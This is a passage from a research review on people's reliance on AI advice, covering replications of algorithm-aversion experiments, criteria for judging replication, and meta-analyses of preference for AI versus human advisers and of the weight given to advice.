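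A single laboratory could start with only two protocols and four gaps between the AI's accuracy and people's own. With 200 participants in each of the eight conditions, it would need 1,600 in total. This experiment could directly test whether the accuracy gap determines when making a first decision protects people from wrong advice and when it makes them easier to mislead.

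## Which findings have been replicated, and what stands in the way

People who design or buy AI advice have to rely on existing findings for now, because a large programme of new experiments would take years. How much weight a finding deserves depends partly on whether anyone has obtained it again, and researchers in this field have rarely tried. Six searches in late 2026 (two of the open web, three of a preprint server and one of the medical database PubMed) found only one study of reliance presented as a replication of another team's experiment. They found no registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results before anyone collects data. The searches were not exhaustive, and other replications may be reported in papers whose titles don't mention them.

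### Algorithm aversion after seeing errors

The most often repeated finding is that people choose a model less often after seeing it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues found this in 410 people on the airline task and again in 1,036. They published their data, and *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of an online guide to replication, reruns the analysis of the larger experiment. The data cover 1,440 people, of whom 217 failed attention checks and 187 stopped before choosing whether to use the model, which leaves the published 1,036. After small fixes to the original code, the results match the paper. Among people who had not seen the model's forecasts, 302 of 528 (57%) chose it, compared with 217 of 508 (43%) among those who had. Making practice forecasts and seeing one's own errors had no significant effect on this choice (p = 0.58).

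The rerun makes a calculation error unlikely, but it uses the same participants. *Blame the machine?*, published in 2022, reports a 2018 experiment with new participants, 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. They imagined running the IT department of a large company and predicted how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some read that the best-scoring employees would be promoted, and others that the worst-scoring would lose their jobs. Participants could make all ten predictions themselves or hand them all to an algorithm. About half first went through ten practice rounds that showed the algorithm's predictions and the true scores.

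| | Large airline experiment | German experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,036 | 288 |
| Model's average error | about half of people's | about the same as people's |
| Chose the model without seeing it perform | 57% | 30% |
| Chose the model after seeing it perform | 43% | 15% |
| Drop, with 95% confidence interval | 14 points (8 to 21) | 15 points (6 to 25) |

*Blame the machine?* describes its effect as only a third as large as the one in the 2015 paper and suggests that countries differ in their trust in AI. The size comparison can't be right for the largest 2015 experiment. The German effect, measured as a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is 0.18, while the public data for the 1,036 Americans in that experiment give a correlation of 0.14. Before looking for a cultural explanation, one would want to know which 2015 experiment the German result fell short of.

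The German and American participants did differ in how often they used the algorithm overall. Even without practice rounds, only 30% of the German participants chose it. They had less to gain from it, since its average error was 20.0 points on a 100-point scale and theirs was 20.7. Whether this counts as aversion depends on the definition. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only when the algorithm recognizably offers the best result, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. Under the narrower definition, the German participants may have shown no aversion, although seeing the algorithm perform changed their choices as much as it had changed the Americans'.

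The German result could be due to dropout, which its p-value (below 0.01) does not account for. The survey link reached 574 people and half of them finished, 158 without practice rounds and 130 with them. Practice made the session longer, so impatient people may have quit during the extra rounds. If those people were also more willing to hand over the work, the remaining participants would choose the algorithm less often even if practice had changed nobody's mind.

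The drop was significant for promotions (p < 0.01) but not for dismissals (p = 0.08), though the two drops did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.50). The experiment therefore supports the original finding but does not show that the result depends on the kind of decision.

### Judging whether a replication succeeded

Researchers use several criteria to judge whether a finding has replicated, and the same result can pass some and fail others. For example, an original study with 30 people per group might report an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and a replication with 400 per group might find 0.15.

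| Criterion | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | p = 0.03 | success |
| The new estimate lies inside the original 95% interval | 0.15 is between 0.08 and 1.12 | success |
| The original estimate lies inside the new 95% interval | 0.6 is not between 0.01 and 0.29 | failure |
| The original study could have detected the new effect | 0.15 is significantly below 0.4 | failure |

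The last criterion, the small-telescopes approach, tests whether the new effect is significantly smaller than the effect the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting. With 30 people per group, that threshold is about 0.4. If the new effect is significantly below it, the original study had little chance of detecting an effect that small. For example, a study with 30 people per group would detect an effect of 0.15 only about 9% of the time. The effect may still be real, but then the evidence for it comes from the replication.

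In practice, too, the replication rate depends on the criterion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By statistical significance, 49% of the papers replicated. Across 13 criteria, the rate ranged from 29%, when the original estimate had to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, to 75%, when the researchers pooled the old and new results. Pooling is lenient because it includes the original result in the evidence used to test that result.

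The German experiment passes all four tests in the table when compared with the large airline experiment. Its small sample helps it pass, because the resulting wide interval is consistent with a broad range of effects.

A replication also has to include the measure that showed the original effect. In an experiment described in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but they agreed with both equally often. Because the aversion appeared only in response times, a follow-up that recorded only answers would not reproduce it.

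### Results that showed no effect

Three experiments that found little or nothing are often relevant to arguments about aversion, though none of them repeats an earlier study closely.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a March 2025 experiment in which 349 people in the United Kingdom judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. The answers were identical whether participants were told that they came from economists, told that they came from AI chatbots, or told nothing about the source. Some participants saw questions with clear mathematical solutions, and others saw questions that called for opinion or policy judgement. Participants earned £0.50 for each correct judgement.

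The source made no significant difference to judgements of either kind of question. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. This is the right test for claiming that an effect is absent, since a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was small. However, the margin was generous. It was 1.5 points on a score equal to the number of answers judged correct minus the number judged incorrect. Changing one judgement moves this score by two points, so the margin corresponds to three quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points. If the AI label had cut approval from 70% to 60%, the two sources would still have counted as equivalent.

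For the opinion questions, where the theory predicted aversion, the evidence is only a nonsignificant difference between groups of 67 and 68 people. The study therefore gives some evidence against a general dislike of AI answers. It does not test whether people avoid an algorithm after seeing it fail, because participants received no feedback on their judgements before the end of the experiment. A more sensitive design is feasible. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* had a planned sample of 618 participants, calculated to be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in how often people preferred AI advice to an expert's.

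Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) tested whether people rely more on an AI that tends to agree with them in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, answering before and after they saw the AI's estimate. The researchers used two models with the same overall accuracy (66%). On ten difficult cases, they chose which model's prediction to show so that the AI agreed with the participant nine times, five times or once. They then measured reliance on the AI in 15 further cases. They also varied whether correct predictions of rearrest paid more than, less than or the same as correct predictions of no rearrest.

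Fogliato and colleagues found that earlier agreement and payment had almost no effect on how often people's final answers matched the AI's. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people use agreement as a sign of reliability, but they studied cases where people were confident and saw only yes-or-no predictions, so their finding may not hold under other conditions. Fogliato and colleagues also mention small effects and limited sample size as a possible explanation for their result. They had 493 usable participants, or about 80 for each combination of agreement level and feedback condition. Groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

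The same experiment gives some support to the aversion finding. Participants who had learned the true outcomes during the first 15 cases later agreed with the AI less. In the group that the AI had mostly contradicted, agreement was 66% with feedback and 76% without. Agreeing less was not necessarily a mistake, because the two models gave opposite predictions on the ten difficult cases. One model was therefore always wrong, and the advice participants saw on those cases was probably right only about half the time.

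In a third example, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports that similar shares of participants initially adopted financial advice from a human (56%) and unexplained advice from an algorithm (57.7%). By the seventh day of the experiment, adoption was 16.3 percentage points higher for the algorithm (p = 0.013), but by the tenth day the gap was no longer significant. Whether the experiment showed algorithm appreciation therefore depended on the day it ended.

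### Explanations and cognitive forcing

The searches found no direct replication of the best-known experiments on explanations or cognitive forcing, but different teams have reached similar conclusions about explanations using different tasks. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that an AI's predictions made people more accurate on two real datasets, and that adding explanations had no significant further effect. Bansal and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about overall accuracy. The 2020 paper points out that without a group who saw only the predictions, the researchers would have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

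This agreement covers only the average. Bansal and colleagues found opposite effects for right and wrong advice, and a replication that reports only total accuracy can't test for them.

The original evidence for cognitive forcing is a single experiment in which 199 people made decisions about meals. Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve decisions when the AI was wrong, and therefore improve them overall, but only the first prediction held. Later work has mostly tested the idea in new settings. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted writing, where people review an AI's plan for a piece of work. Because the task is different, a failure to find the effect there would not show that the original result was a fluke.

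Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for a first answer partly because Buçinca and colleagues had concluded that this reduces over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues have since found the opposite on a different task. Repeating the meal experiment would not be difficult, because the AI was simulated and a new team would need only the photographs, ingredient lists and recommendations.

### How often online experiments replicate

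No one knows what share of reliance findings direct replications would confirm. The nearest comparison is with other experiments on paid online participants. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 social science experiments that the leading journal PNAS published between 2015 and 2018. All 26 recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworker marketplace that many studies of AI advice also use.

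Fourteen of the 26 replications (54%) gave a significant result in the original direction. Effects averaged 45% of their original size across all 26 and about 70% among the 14 successes, so a finding can be real but weaker than first reported.

The researchers chose the 26 studies from a pool of 41 after 162 social scientists had bet on which would replicate. They repeated the 12 with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others. Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. Informed readers can apparently spot some weak findings, and a similar market could help researchers studying AI advice decide what to repeat first.

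If effects in reliance research shrink as much as they did in Holzmeister and colleagues' replications, most studies are too small to serve as replications. An effect reported as 0.5 standard deviations would be about 0.23, and a replication would need roughly 310 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 people in total. Holzmeister and colleagues' replications averaged 1,018 people, 3.5 times as many as the original studies.

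The comparison is only a rough guide because those experiments covered many subjects, and each had to have a significant result to qualify. A field that publishes more null results might do better.

### Closed data and custom-built software

Repeating an experiment requires its materials, which Collins (2025) reports were often hard to get in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. Of the hundreds of papers he read while looking for ideas to use in financial services, he says fewer than 10% had data openly available in a repository. When he wrote to researchers to ask for materials, about 20% of his requests brought them within a day, often with an offer of help, but most got no reply. The helpful replies typically came from economics, management and business schools rather than from computer science.

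These figures reflect one reader's experience. Collins does not list the papers or say how he chose them, so a systematic count could be higher or lower. There are exceptions. Dietvorst and colleagues posted their data, and *Would I regret being different?* (2025) has its software, data and analysis code in a public repository. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, promises a replication package on publication, so readers of the preprint have to wait for it.

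Collins also quotes the mid-2025 rules of the conferences where much of this research appears. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, strongly encouraged supplementary materials but labelled them optional. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, strongly encouraged researchers to submit code. The ACM, a computing society that publishes many conference papers, recommended sharing materials but didn't require it. These rules may have changed since.

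He expects no wave of failed replications, because rebuilding a custom model and interface costs too much for anyone to try. He thinks practitioners will instead drop whatever doesn't work. This is less reassuring for AI advice than for other products, because a company can easily measure whether people click on a recommendation but often learns late, or never, whether advice was correct. It also has little reason to publish what it finds.

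Replication also takes less work than it seems to when the cases are fixed in advance, because a new team needs only the model's recommendation for each case. The agreement experiment by Fogliato and colleagues switched between two models in response to each participant, but it drew on 82 cases, so a list of 164 estimates, two for each case, would replace both models. The interface is harder to share, though screenshots and the wording of the instructions would help. The wording matters because, as *Knowing About Knowing* notes, descriptions of human and algorithmic advisers can change how competent each seems, and this may produce aversion in one study and appreciation in another.

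Flexible analysis is harder to fix afterward. Fogliato and colleagues excluded 369 of their 862 participants for failing deliberately strict attention checks. A looser rule would have produced a different sample and perhaps a different result. In the financial advice study, the p-value of 0.013 for day seven is weaker evidence if any of the first ten days could have been reported as the main result. A standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005.

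Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, removes much of this freedom. Antoniou preregistered five hypotheses and labelled one further comparison as exploratory, so readers can tell planned tests from later ideas. Preregistration does not guarantee a good plan, as the 15-point margin shows. For researchers who want to go further, *Replication report resources*, from the same online guide as the rerun, lists templates for registered reports and applies one checklist to the 2015 aversion paper.

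### AI systems that change or disappear

An experiment in which participants consult a live commercial language model can become impossible to repeat exactly, because the model may give different answers a month later or its provider may withdraw it. A decision tree from 2015, by contrast, still gives the same predictions today.

One way to keep a study repeatable when a model changes or is withdrawn is to record its advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a study in which participants could consult the language model Step 3.5 Flash on six questions or decline to answer. In a second study with 310 new people, the researchers replaced the live model with its recorded answers, drawing one of three at random for each question. Another team could show the same 18 answers even if the model were no longer available. The researchers did not preregister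 the second study because it was almost identical to the first.

With recorded answers, the second study tests only how people respond to those 18 answers, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes or express them differently. Recordings also can't replace a conversation in which participants write their own questions and follow-ups. Fixed text is usually the better choice for studying how people treat wrong advice, but studying how people work with current chatbots requires a current chatbot. Repeating that kind of study with next year's model would be a new study, because the product would have changed.

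### When a different result means that people have changed

Replicators have to decide which features of an old experiment matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The choice depends on what the team takes the original claim to be. Researchers face the same difficulty when they repeat an experiment that introduced "an algorithm" to people who had never used a chatbot.

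A dispute outside AI research shows how such assumptions affect whether a finding counts as replicated. Experiment aversion is the tendency to rate an experiment less favourably than the treatments it compares. Mazar and colleagues replicated the original result, then ran six conceptual replications with altered scenarios and measures, and concluded that the effect was neither robust nor general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had confirmed the effect and questioned whether the altered versions justified the conclusion. The same dispute would arise over algorithm aversion if someone changed the task, the adviser and the measure at once and found no effect.

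People's choices on the airline task may really have changed over time. In the 2015 paper's large experiment, 145 of the 267 people who had seen no forecasts (54%) chose the model's forecasts over their own, compared with 66% in the later study by Logg and colleagues. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but differences in participants or instructions could also explain it.

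Even if people have changed in this way, the main claim of the 2015 paper could still hold, because it concerns the drop in reliance after people see a model perform. The German experiment found a similar drop from a much lower starting point. To show that the claim no longer holds, researchers would have to repeat both conditions and find no drop.

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning participants to the original materials or an updated version, such as one that replaces the statistical model with a chatbot. If the drop appeared only in the updated version, the old materials would probably have lost their meaning for participants. If it appeared in neither, the original result might have been a fluke, or people might have become used to seeing AI make mistakes. Researchers could then check whether the drop still appears among participants who seldom use AI. That evidence would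 be suggestive at best, because these participants also differ from regular users in age, education and many other ways. Repeating the same experiment every two years would give better evidence, because it would help distinguish a gradual decline from an effect that never existed.

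## Meta-analyses of preference and of the weight given to advice

Few teams have tried repeating experiments one by one, which is slow. Since 2022, several teams have taken the quicker route of pooling existing studies. Most of them compared people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human. One team instead pooled studies of how far people move towards advice, whoever gives it.

### A small average preference for humans

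*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 172 studies in 72 articles, with 76,142 participants, to examine when and why consumers resist AI. The average effect was d = −0.21, where d is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples, so people responded less favourably to AI than to humans on average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rating of an AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44% of the time.

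Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, examined which features of an AI make people accept it. They searched a business database and the references of three earlier reviews for experiments that compared acceptance of an AI with acceptance of a human. They kept only articles from peer-reviewed outlets in the top half of their discipline by impact factor, which left 287 effects from 136 studies in 61 articles, with 119,358 participants. The average effect was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08).

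The two results are similar but not independent, because both teams drew on the same research on consumers and algorithms, and many experiments probably count in both averages. Li and colleagues also list a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues that tests a theory of when people prefer AI. A larger one they list, *Automated Versus Human Agents* by Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), includes 943 effects on customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms.

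The effects behind both averages vary widely between studies. I² is 96% in *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output that Zehnle and colleagues put online, and 93% in the data of Li and colleagues. A quarter of the effects Li and colleagues collected were above 0.26 and another quarter were below −0.43, with positive values favouring the AI.

Li and colleagues checked for publication bias in four ways and found little sign of it. Those checks could miss a bias towards surprising results in both directions, and restricting the sample to higher-ranked outlets may make such a bias worse. Zehnle and colleagues left the results of their bias tests out of the online output to keep it short, but readers can run them from the source script.

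### AI that advises and AI that acts

Much of the average preference for humans comes from AI that does more than advise. Zehnle and colleagues classified the AI as having extensive autonomy in 351 effects, which averaged −0.28. In the 86 effects where the AI had limited autonomy, which is closer to advice, the average was −0.05 and not significantly different from zero (p = 0.41).

Li and colleagues similarly distinguished advisory AI, which gave non-binding advice, from performative AI, which carried out the task with little or no human intervention. Acceptance was 0.17 lower for performative AI (p = 0.015). Given the overall average and the number of effects of each kind, this implies averages of roughly −0.06 for advisory AI and −0.23 for performative AI.

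Neither analysis gives good evidence that people, on average, prefer a human to AI when they keep the final decision themselves. The −0.21 figure mostly describes responses to AI doing a human's job, so a hospital could not rely on it to predict how its radiologists would treat a program's suggestions.

Li and colleagues relate these results to a broader distinction between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. They expect people who see an AI as a tool to care about what it does for them and what it costs, and people who see it as an agent to judge it more as they would judge a person. The two views lead to opposite predictions about some features.

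| Feature | If people see a tool | If people see an agent | Estimated difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose rather than specialist AI | higher, because one system covers many needs | lower, because people want a specialist | +0.28 (p = 0.007) |
| Using the AI costs money | lower | higher, because a price suggests competence | +0.37 (p = 0.044) |
| User takes part in the process | lower, because it takes effort | higher, because it gives control | +0.05 (p = 0.60) |

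The first result fits the tool view, the second fits the agent view, and the third fits neither. The result for cost depends on eight effects, and its direction changed when Li and colleagues varied the model. The preference for general-purpose AI appeared only after they adjusted for other features. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.06 (p = 0.57). Their full model has 22 predictors for 136 studies, about six studies per predictor, while the usual rule is at least ten.

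The coders recorded features of each AI, such as whether it looked or talked like a human, but not whether participants thought of it as a tool or an agent. The theory's contrast between tools and agents is therefore an interpretation of the results.

### Bystanders and decision-makers

Another meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate its content. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to follow it. Decision-makers' preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because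 it had little personal relevance.

The summary describes bystanders as seeing AI advice as equally valid, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equality. The summary also gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how far apart the two groups were.

Zehnle and colleagues' data suggest the same, at least for recent studies. In articles published from 2020 on, people's judgements of an AI's performance or competence averaged 0.02, which is effectively no preference, while behavioural responses still averaged −0.19. People may now regard AI as about as competent as a human but still be reluctant to use it. However, *Descriptive Statistics* does not directly test the difference between these two averages.

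Based on its findings, the American Marketing Association recommends human advisers for sensitive, high-stakes matters such as healthcare, and AI for routine ones. This makes sense if the goal is for people to accept the advice. But if the AI's medical advice were more accurate, a clinic that followed the recommendation would be giving patients the less accurate adviser because they preferred it.

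### Is aversion an artefact of method?

Zehnle and colleagues write in their abstract that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it" and report that effects shrink as ecological validity (resemblance to real life) increases. If so, aversion should be weaker in studies with real stakes, real behaviour or real settings.

The table compares the relevant results of the two meta-analyses. Positive numbers mean that responses to the AI were more favourable when the feature was present. Zehnle and colleagues tested each feature separately, while Li and colleagues included all of theirs in a single model.

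| Feature of the study | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had incentives | +0.07 (p = 0.54) | +0.36 (p < 0.001) |
| Outcome was behavioural | +0.09 (p = 0.29) | −0.27 (p < 0.001) |
| Field or real-world setting | −0.04 (p = 0.80) | −0.04 (p = 0.85) |
| Rich presentation rather than text only | −0.06 (p = 0.68) | not coded |
| Each participant saw both AI and human | −0.19 (p = 0.040) | +0.01 (p = 0.90) |
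| The human was an expert | −0.27 (p = 0.012) | not coded |

None of the first four features made a significant difference in the data of Zehnle and colleagues, and two of the four differences are in the opposite direction from their claim. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for incentives runs from about −0.15 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with incentives either removing the aversion entirely or making it worse. Several features could also have small effects that add up in studies that combine them, and testing each feature separately would miss this.

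Incentives have the best support, since Li and colleagues found that they had a large effect. They counted only rewards beyond the payment for taking part as incentives, and 72 of their effects came from studies that offered such rewards. But the estimate comes from the model with 22 predictors, and it conflicts with the other team's result.

The results for behaviour seem to contradict each other, partly because the teams defined it differently. Li and colleagues included intentions, and so classed 160 of their 287 effects as behavioural. Zehnle and colleagues identified a behavioural outcome in only 67 of 440. Li and colleagues' finding also depends on adjustment. Without it, the averages for behaviour (−0.17) and attitudes (−0.12) did not differ significantly (p = 0.74).

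Neither team could say much about real settings, because Zehnle and colleagues had only 21 effects from the field and Li and colleagues had only seven from real-world use. The claim that aversion fades outside the laboratory may be true, but hardly anyone has collected the data to test it.

Which human the AI is compared with seems to matter more than how realistic the study is. In 81% of the effects that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, people compared the AI with an expert. Where the human was not an expert, the average effect was 0.01. Similarly, in Logg and colleagues' airline experiment, the share of people choosing the model depended on whose judgement it would replace. Whether the expert comparison makes the result an artefact depends on the application. Patients can usually turn to a doctor, so the comparison is right for them, but someone planning a holiday may have only a friend to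 ask.

The p-value for this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zehnle and colleagues report about 30 such comparisons, and one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The difference between extensive and limited autonomy (p < 0.001) is less likely to be due to chance.

### Type of AI, task and year

Robots drew the most negative responses, with an average effect of −0.83, while the averages for algorithms, AI assistants and AI systems were between −0.17 and −0.24. Only 13 effects concerned robots, so they have little influence on the overall result.

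Resistance was also stronger in some domains than in others. The average effect was −0.45 in legal matters and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, compared with −0.12 in operations and management. Transportation had the most negative average, −0.80, but this was based on only seven effects and did not differ significantly from the average for operations and management (p = 0.07).

Zehnle and colleagues' pooled averages did not differ significantly between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26; p = 0.37). This gives little support to what *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* describes as a common finding, that people prefer algorithms for objective tasks and humans for subjective ones when they choose or rate advisers.

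Both teams found that resistance has declined. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average went from −0.42 for articles published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 for those from 2020 on. Li and colleagues estimate an increase of 0.02 a year, or only about 0.10 over five years. Either trend could come from a change in people, in AI or in what researchers chose to study. The newest articles in Zehnle and colleagues' data date from 2023, so most of the experiments must have taken place before chatbots were widely used. The average for 2020 on is therefore already out of date as a description of how people respond to AI.

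This could change, because the same team shares its data and code in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository* and invites other researchers to submit new effects.

### What the average predicts for a new study

Zehnle and colleagues report a prediction interval from −1.20 to +0.78, so the true effect in a new study could be a strong preference for either the human or the AI. A bank therefore could not tell from this interval whether its customers would respond worse to an AI than to a human.

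The standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.5. If they follow a normal distribution, about 34% of new studies would have a true effect in favour of the AI and about 66% would have one in favour of the human. The preference for the human would be more than half a standard deviation in about 28% of new studies and weaker in the other 38%.

Knowing more about the AI does not improve this forecast much. The 0.23 gap between AIs with extensive and limited autonomy is one of the clearest in the data, but it explains only about 3% of the variance in true effects. For an AI with limited autonomy, the prediction interval would still run from about −1.0 to +0.9.

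More than half of the variance (56%) is between effects from the same article. The same researchers, often using similar materials, got quite different results when they changed the outcome or the condition. A bank could therefore learn from a small study of its own, but it would have to measure the response it cares about.

The average is also a poor basis for deciding how large a new study should be. With two groups and the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, a true difference of 0.21 standard deviations requires about 360 people per group. If the difference in the new setting is 0.5, about 63 per group are enough, but if it is 0.05, the study needs about 6,300 per group.

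### How far people move towards advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that directly measured how much people use advice, which a preference for one adviser does not reveal. Studies had to follow the judge-advisor system, calculate the weight of advice with the standard formula or a variant, and appear in English. The team searched four databases in February 2020 and asked researchers for unpublished data. The analysis covered 346 effects from 129 datasets in 53 articles, with 17,296 people in total.

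The average weight given to advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variance. The standard deviation of the true weights was about 0.16, which gives a prediction interval from about 0.07 to 0.71.

The description of the adviser made the most difference. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues write in their discussion that the low-quality and neutral descriptions did not differ in effect, but the difference was significant in their model with several predictors (p = 0.037).

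People's age, gender and national culture had no detectable effect on the weight they gave to advice. Rewards for accuracy had an effect when the team tested them alone, but not after it adjusted for how the adviser was described and the type of task. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of stock prices.

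Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as the rational benchmark, which is right only if the judge and the adviser are equally accurate. If their errors are unbiased and unrelated, the best weight for the adviser is

judge's squared error ÷ (judge's squared error + adviser's squared error)

where each error is the typical size of that person's mistakes. An adviser whose typical error is half the judge's deserves a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. One whose typical error is twice the judge's deserves 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2.

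If the descriptions in these studies had matched such advisers, moving 48% of the way towards the good adviser's advice would be far too little, and moving 32% of the way towards the bad adviser's would be too much. People would under-rely and over-rely in the same experiment, even though they adjusted in the right direction when the description changed. The meta-analysis can't show whether this happened, because the team could code the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effects.

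Bailey and colleagues found some sign of publication bias. Small studies tended to report higher weights on advice than large ones (p = 0.012), and the standard correction added eight missing studies with low weights. People may therefore discount advice more than the average weight of 0.39 suggests.

### Algorithmic advisers

This meta-analysis counts advice from algorithms as advice, but it does not include the type of adviser, human or algorithm, as a predictor. At least six of the 129 datasets involve algorithms. These six come from Logg and colleagues and include 1,228 people. In their photograph task, labeling the advice as coming from an algorithm raised its weight by 0.15. Bailey and colleagues' table gives only the average across the two labels, 0.38, so it does not show the difference that the experiment was designed to find.

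That lost difference is almost as large as the difference between advisers of apparently low and high quality (0.16). This is consistent with people treating the word "algorithm" as a sign of good advice, but it doesn't prove it, since two differences can be similar in size for different reasons.

A web search in October 2026 found no finished meta-analysis comparing the weight people give to human and algorithmic advice, though a single search could easily miss one. A team based in Amsterdam is working on the question. Shalvi (2023), in *Meta-analysis*, asked researchers on the team's behalf for published and unpublished experiments on algorithmic advice. The team planned to cover choices between advisers, ratings of advisers and the weight of advice, and to compare algorithmic advice with human advice, no advice and theoretical benchmarks.

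In the 2026 conference abstract *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues announce a meta-analysis of the weight of advice that uses a dual hurdle model. A hurdle model estimates how often people give an extreme response, such as ignoring the advice, separately from how far they otherwise move toward it. An average weight of 0.39 could mean that everyone moves 39% of the way to the advice, or that 39% of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. A designer would need to treat users quite differently in these two cases.

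At the same conference, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues presented *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, which reports two preregistered experiments. Participants saw feedback showing that an algorithm was good but not perfect, and all received identical advice under different labels. The team expected people to discount the algorithm's advice and hoped that combining it with human advice would help. Instead, participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human's, and gave the combined advice no more weight than the algorithm's alone.

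Darrah and colleagues describe this as a failure to replicate algorithm aversion. The result is good evidence that seeing an algorithm's mistakes does not always make people discount its advice more than a human's. But Dietvorst and colleagues had compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, rather than comparing responses to different labels. People could lose some confidence in an algorithm after seeing its mistakes and still give its advice more weight than a stranger's.

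### Attitude, choice and weight

It would be convenient to put all these averages on one scale, but they measure different things.

| Meta-analysis | What it measures | Average | I² | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | feelings, judgements and behaviour towards an AI, minus those towards a human | −0.21 standard deviations | 96% | results not in the online output |
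| Li and colleagues | attitudes, intentions and use for an AI, minus those for a human | −0.15 standard deviations | 93% | little sign |
| Bailey and colleagues | share of the distance moved towards any advice | 0.39 of the distance | over 99% | some sign |

A value of zero in the first two rows means that people treat an AI and a human alike, while in the third row it would mean that people ignore advice. The 0.39 therefore can't be used to show that people like advice more than they dislike AI, even after a statistical conversion.

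The same people can also score differently on each measure. For example, loan officers might rate their trust in a piece of software at 4.8 out of 7 and in a colleague at 5.1, a difference of −0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 1.5. If asked to hand a case to one of the two, 60% might pick the colleague. But when revising their own estimates, they might move 45% of the way towards the software's figure and only 35% of the way towards the colleague's. A study of attitudes or choices would report aversion, while a study of weight would report appreciation.

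None of the three measures shows whether people should have followed the advice, though the preference data contain a little evidence on this. Zehnle and colleagues recorded how the AI's performance compared with the human's for only 165 of their 440 effects. Where the AI performed worse, the average was −0.53, and preferring the human was sensible. Where it performed better, the average was −0.11 and not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27). Li and colleagues had 21 effects in which people perceived the AI as more capable than a human, and their estimates imply an average of roughly +0.09 for these. Rejecting an AI that really is better is the form of aversion that should most worry a hospital or a bank, but the two teams together had at most 56 effects that could test for it.

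## Meta-analyses of how well people perform with AI

People can like an adviser and follow its advice and still make bad decisions, so a meta-analysis of whether AI improves decisions has to pool experiments that score people's final answers. Vaccaro and colleagues did this for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. The search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified contain 106 experiments and 370 effects.

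### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

| People with AI compared with | All 370 effects (95% confidence interval) | AI better alone (249 effects) | People better alone (121 effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | −0.53 | +2.20 |
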